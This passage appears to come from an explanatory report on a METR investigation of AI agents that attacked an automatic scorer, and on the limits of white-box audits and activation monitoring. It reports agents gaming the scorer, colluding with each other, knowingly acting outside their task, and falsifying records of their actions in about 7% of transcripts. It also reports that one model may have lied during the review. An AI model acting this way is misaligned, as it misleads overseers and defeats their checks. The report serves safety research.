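The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents soon found another way to produce the answers the automatic scorer expected, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Stealing the answers is a less convincing motive, because the agents could already produce them.

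Judging from the transcripts, individual agents seem to have recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. METR did not investigate this.

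The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence of their motives only if they weren't writing it to mislead a reader. They did try to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though METR found only small tests of the technique. When the agents explained the falsification in their chains of thought, they wrote about deceiving the scorer, not people. They showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why the agents assumed the scorer would ignore their chains of thought, but the assumption makes their stated reasons more credible.

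METR was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its motives look better than they were. Sol was also one of the models in the incident. METR didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

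Both of METR's main sources were text. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The investigators couldn't query it, so they couldn't record its activations or rerun a situation with one belief suppressed, as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 4.5. Such an experiment might have shown whether the agents would still have attacked if they had believed the scorer checked only the answer.

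METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had called for investigations into such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

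### No claim to have ruled out a hidden aim

Neither the Sonnet 4.5 card nor the Astra card claims that a white-box result alone can rule out a hidden aim. Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 engaged in sophisticated strategic deception, but said its experiments couldn't rule it out. It recommends white-box audits as a standard part of safety evaluations. It also argues that even perfectly understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough, because developers need to see the model act in realistic, high-stakes situations.

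The Google DeepMind experiment with sparse autoencoders looked for harmful intent in users' prompts, not in the model. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative for Astra, and regards the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm. It has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour will carry over to new situations.
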